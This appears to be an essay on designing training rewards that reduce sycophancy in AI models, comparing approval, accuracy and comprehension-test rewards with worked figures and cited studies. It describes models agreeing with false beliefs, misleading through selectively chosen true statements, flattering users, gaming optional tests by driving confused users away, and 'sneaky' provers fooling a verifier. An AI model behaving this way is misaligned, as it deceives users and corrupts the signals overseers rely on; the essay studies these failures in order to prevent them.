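Before training, the model agrees with the user 25% of the time. Fairly strong training (β = 5) raises this to 60% with approval and 62% with the reply-based key, but lowers it to 2% with the independent key. Replacing approval with a reply-based test would therefore not make the model less sycophantic. Users would understand its replies, including those that wrongly agreed they needed antibiotics.

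This can happen even if the agreeing reply isn't the easiest to understand. If its reply-based score were 0.70, below the clear correction's, the covariance would still be positive (+0.031) because the dense and vague replies lower the alternatives' average score. Gentle training would then still increase agreement, although hard enough training would favour the clear correction.

Shapira and colleagues argue that if a reward is meant to track objective correctness but favours agreement, someone has specified it badly. Users' misguided preferences explain the bias in approval, but when the answer key is based on the reply, the fault lies with whoever decided what counts as a correct answer.

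### Do people understand agreeable replies better?

The example assumes that the person with a cold finds agreement easier to take in than correction. Research on reading supports this for inferences, but not for recall.

Karimi and Richter (2021), in *Text-belief consistency effects in L2 readers*, studied 82 Iranian students of English. The students read two texts, one arguing that native speakers make better language teachers and the other that non-native speakers do. Some students already favoured one side, some the other, and some neither. This mix of opinions matters because in most earlier studies nearly everyone had the same opinion, so students might have understood one text better only because it was easier.

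A recognition test measured how well students remembered the text and how well they understood the situation it described, including what they could infer from it. Students understood the situation much better when the text agreed with them, but they didn't remember the text any better. Knowing more about the subject improved understanding but didn't remove the advantage of reading a text they agreed with. The students were reading in a second language, which may leave less attention for working through an unwelcome argument, so the effect could be smaller for people reading in their first language.

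Older research on memory also gives little reason to expect that people remember agreeable information better. The meta-analysis described in *Do Attitudes Affect Memory?* found this advantage only inconsistently. People often carefully examine information they dislike, if only to argue against it, and then remember it fairly well.

Inference questions measure understanding better than recall questions do, but with a reply-based key they are also the most likely to reward agreement. An independent key avoids most of this problem.

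### Is this accuracy training under another name?

If most of the benefit comes from the independent key, a developer could skip the users and have an expert mark the reply. Suppose the expert gives 1 to both corrections and 0 to the agreeing and vague replies. The covariance is then −0.125, and after training with β = 5 the model agrees less than 1% of the time. The objection is therefore right for plain agreement with a false belief, where accuracy training beats the comprehension reward on this measure and is much cheaper.

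Training on comprehension rewards the clear correction more than the dense one. The expert gives both full marks, so after accuracy training the model writes each about half the time. Users then average 65% on the independent test. When the model is trained on the independent comprehension score instead, users average 71%. The gap would be larger if the dense reply were harder to follow.

Training for accuracy alone can also make replies harder to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) rewarded a model only for solving school maths problems correctly. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was right became slower and less accurate as training went on.

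The researchers then trained a much smaller model, the verifier, to tell right solutions from wrong ones. They trained the large model both as a "helpful" prover, which had to convince the verifier with correct solutions, and as a "sneaky" prover, which had to convince it with wrong ones. They repeated this over several rounds so that the verifier learned from the wrong solutions that had fooled it. By the end, people could judge the helpful solutions about as well as those of the original model, and more of the solutions were correct. But the model solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

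Judging a maths solution isn't the same as understanding advice, but the experiment is good evidence that accuracy doesn't guarantee clarity. It also shows the danger of rewarding persuasion alone. The researchers rewarded a model only for convincing a verifier about a thousandth of its size. Until the verifier had been through several rounds of training, fewer than a fifth of the model's solutions ended up correct.

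A model can also mislead people without stating anything false. The assistant might tell the person with a cold, "Lots of people who take antibiotics for a cold feel better within a week." This is true because most people with colds feel better within a week with or without antibiotics. An expert who checked each sentence would find no mistake, but a user asked whether the antibiotics had helped might well say yes.

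*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows why sycophancy can mislead even a perfectly rational user. Its test is based on a classic puzzle in which people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and have to work out the rule. Many guess "even numbers that go up by two", when the rule is "any numbers that go up". If an assistant offers only examples that fit the guess, such as 8, 10, 12, the user never finds the mistake.

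The user assumes that the examples come from the true rule, but the assistant chose them to fit the user's guess. Suppose the user initially considers the two rules equally likely, and 8, 10, 12 is ten times as likely to come up under the narrower, wrong rule. By Bayes' rule, the user's belief in the wrong rule should rise from 50% to 10/11, or 91%, even though every example was correct and the user reasoned properly.

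An expert could mark the assistant down for misleading users, but would have to predict what users would conclude from its reply. A comprehension test measures their conclusions directly. It therefore adds most when the facts in a reply are correct but their selection or wording misleads users.

Developers could also handle accuracy and clarity separately. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), one model solved the problem and a second learned to rewrite the solution to be easier to check. The solutions became more legible without becoming less accurate, though the researchers have yet to measure the improvement with people at scale. For medical advice, a pharmacist could approve the content before a second model learned to explain it. An answer key based on the reply would then be much safer, because its answers would already be right. The developer would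 still have to check that the second model hadn't changed the advice or left anything out.

### When there is no agreed answer

Nobody can write a conventional answer key for whether someone should leave a secure job to open a café. A test could still include questions about relevant facts, such as how long the user's savings would last, or a request for the best reason against the user's preferred choice.

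Someone still has to decide which considerations matter. An answer key written by an accountant might cover only money, and training on it would push the assistant to focus on money too. Cheng and colleagues faced a similar problem when they used Reddit users' judgements as a standard, because those judgements mainly reflect Western and American norms. Giving the model each side of a quarrel partly avoids the problem, because a model that tells both people they are in the right isn't applying a consistent standard. This would need a separate reward, since it tests the model's consistency rather than the user's understanding.

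### Simple rules and coached answers

A comprehension reward can favour advice that is too simple. The rule "Antibiotics never help with a cough or cold" is easy to remember, but a better reply would add that a cold sometimes leads to a bacterial infection, such as pneumonia, which may need antibiotics. Suppose people who read the simple rule get 95% on questions about ordinary colds and 10% on questions about exceptions, while people who read the fuller reply get 80% and 60%. On a test with four ordinary questions and one exception, readers of the simple rule average 3.9 marks and readers of the fuller reply average 3.8. With three ordinary questions and two exceptions, the averages are 3.05 for the simple rule and 3.6 for the fuller reply. The mix of questions therefore affects how much detail a model learns to leave out.

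Teachers face similar incentives. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) studied introductory calculus at the US Air Force Academy, which randomly assigned students to professors. All the professors used the same syllabus and the same exam, which they could see in advance. Professors whose students did best in the introductory course tended to get better ratings, but their students did worse in later, more advanced courses. The professor who ranked last for students' later results ranked sixth for student ratings and seventh for results in the introductory course.

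So a test score taken straight after teaching can mislead in the same way as a rating. The data can't show exactly what the professors did differently, but Carrell and West point out that seeing the exam in advance lets teachers concentrate on what will raise scores. They cite a proposal to use entirely new questions each time. A developer testing an assistant should do this too, and should also retest some users weeks later on problems the assistant never discussed.

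A model can still coach people on the general style of the test even if the questions are new. In Macina and colleagues' tutoring study, the judge model also rejected lessons that gave away a key step by phrasing it as a question, and it had to quote the line that did so. A similar check on medical advice could reject sentences that would help with a test but not with a decision about treatment.

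### Users who don't want a quiz

People who ask about a cold at midnight may not want to answer five test questions. Instead of testing every user, the developer could pay a few thousand volunteers and use their answers to train a simulated user. But volunteers may be more patient and better readers than most users, so the developer would also need to recruit people with limited literacy.

Optional tests also give the model a way to raise its score without helping more users understand. Suppose 60 of 100 users understand a reply and pass the test, for a score of 60%. If a duller reply makes 20 of the confused users give up before the test, 60 of the remaining 80 pass, and the score rises to 75%. A developer can prevent this by paying people to finish or by counting dropouts as failing.

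### Training on the score, or only checking with it

A developer could keep training on approval and use comprehension tests only to decide which model to release. The test would stay fairly reliable because the model would have had no chance to learn the test's weaknesses. It might catch a sycophantic update that users liked. But if approval training had made every candidate sycophantic, the developer would have nothing better to release. Picking the best of many candidates is also a mild form of training on the test, so the developer would still need to replace the questions.

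Another option is to reward a weighted sum of the two scores. In the antibiotics example, the independent comprehension score needs at least 41% of the weight to stop gentle training from increasing agreement. With equal weights and β = 5, agreement falls from 25% to 16%, compared with 2% when comprehension is the only reward.

A less obvious weakness of the mixture is that anything the test doesn't cover depends on approval alone. Suppose two corrections teach the user equally well, but one begins, "You obviously know a lot about health." If users like that one slightly better, any weight on approval, however small, favours the flattering one.

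A stricter design would count approval only for replies that pass the comprehension test. The flattering correction would still win, but the agreeing reply could not make up for a failed test with high approval. This rule may be hard to train with. Kirchner and colleagues tried a similar reward, which counted how convincing a solution was only if it was correct, or only if it was incorrect when the model was playing the sneaky role. Training went worse than with a reward that gave more priority to being convincing, though they may not have found the best settings.

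Extra reward terms can also do harm. *Beyond Direct Answering* (2026) trained a tutor with several combinations of rewards and tested each on 30 questions. Removing one of the three terms raised the tutor's score for guiding students from 0.43 to 0.63 and reduced the number of answers it leaked from seven to four. The result is only suggestive with so few questions, but a developer who combined rewards for comprehension, accuracy and approval would need to test the effect of each.

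For now, it seems better to use comprehension only as a check than to train on it. Simulated users and automatic graders still make mistakes that training could exploit, and an occasional test with real people is useful even if nobody trains on the results.

### An experiment that would decide it

The experiment would train copies of one model in different ways:

- on users' approval;
- on an expert's marks for the accuracy of the reply;
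- on comprehension scores with a reply-based key;
- on comprehension scores with an independent key;
- on an equal mixture of approval and the independent comprehension score.

The original model, without this training, would serve as a comparison. The training methods should differ only in the reward, with the same prompts and amount of training. *StudentSim* used this design to compare chess tutors, so that any differences could be traced to the reward. Each method would need several training runs, because two runs with the same reward can produce noticeably different models.

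Training would use questions with checkable answers, on subjects such as medicines, tax and home repairs. The user would state a false belief in some questions and a true one in others. Real people would supply the first few thousand ratings and test answers. These would be used to train simulated users, which would supply the rest. New people would then use the finished models and take comprehension and discrimination tests, followed by a second comprehension test two weeks later.

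The sycophancy tests would use subjects and formats that had not appeared in training:

| Kind of sycophancy | Test |
|---|---|
| Agreeing with a false belief | The user insists on a wrong answer in history or geography |
| Misleading by selection | The user tries to discover a number rule from the assistant's examples |
| Flattery | The user shares mediocre work that experts have already marked |
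| Hiding bad news | The user asks for a summary of a document with one serious problem |
| Vague hedging | The user asks for a recommendation where experts agree |
| Taking sides | Each person in a quarrel asks separately who was right |

The researchers should keep the results for false beliefs and flattery separate, since an average could hide an increase in flattery if a model had stopped agreeing with false beliefs. They would also need to check how often each model agreed with users who were right, because a model that contradicted everyone would otherwise score very well.

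Users might not notice sycophancy they enjoyed, so people who had not taken part in the conversations could also rate them with *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026). The scale started from nine features, including uncritical evaluation, hedging and excitement.

Before comparing the trained models, the researchers should check that the tests can detect sycophancy. They could instruct one copy of the original model to agree with users and another to stay neutral. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) gave its chatbots identical instructions about tone and style, so that they differed only in how they responded to people's views. A test that couldn't distinguish two such copies would be no use for the main comparison.

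To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sycophancy from 30% to 25%, the researchers would also need about 1,250 independent conversations for each of the two models they were comparing.

If the model trained with the independent key were less sycophantic than the one trained on approval, the new reward would be better, but comprehension might not be the reason. To show that it was, the model would also have to be less sycophantic than the one trained on accuracy. This is most likely on the number-rule test, where an assistant can mislead people without saying anything false. If these two models did equally well on every sycophancy test, developers could use the cheaper accuracy reward against sycophancy and keep comprehension tests for making replies clearer. If the model trained with the reply-based key agreed with false beliefs as often as the one trained on approval, developers would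 know not to base the answer key on an assistant's own replies.
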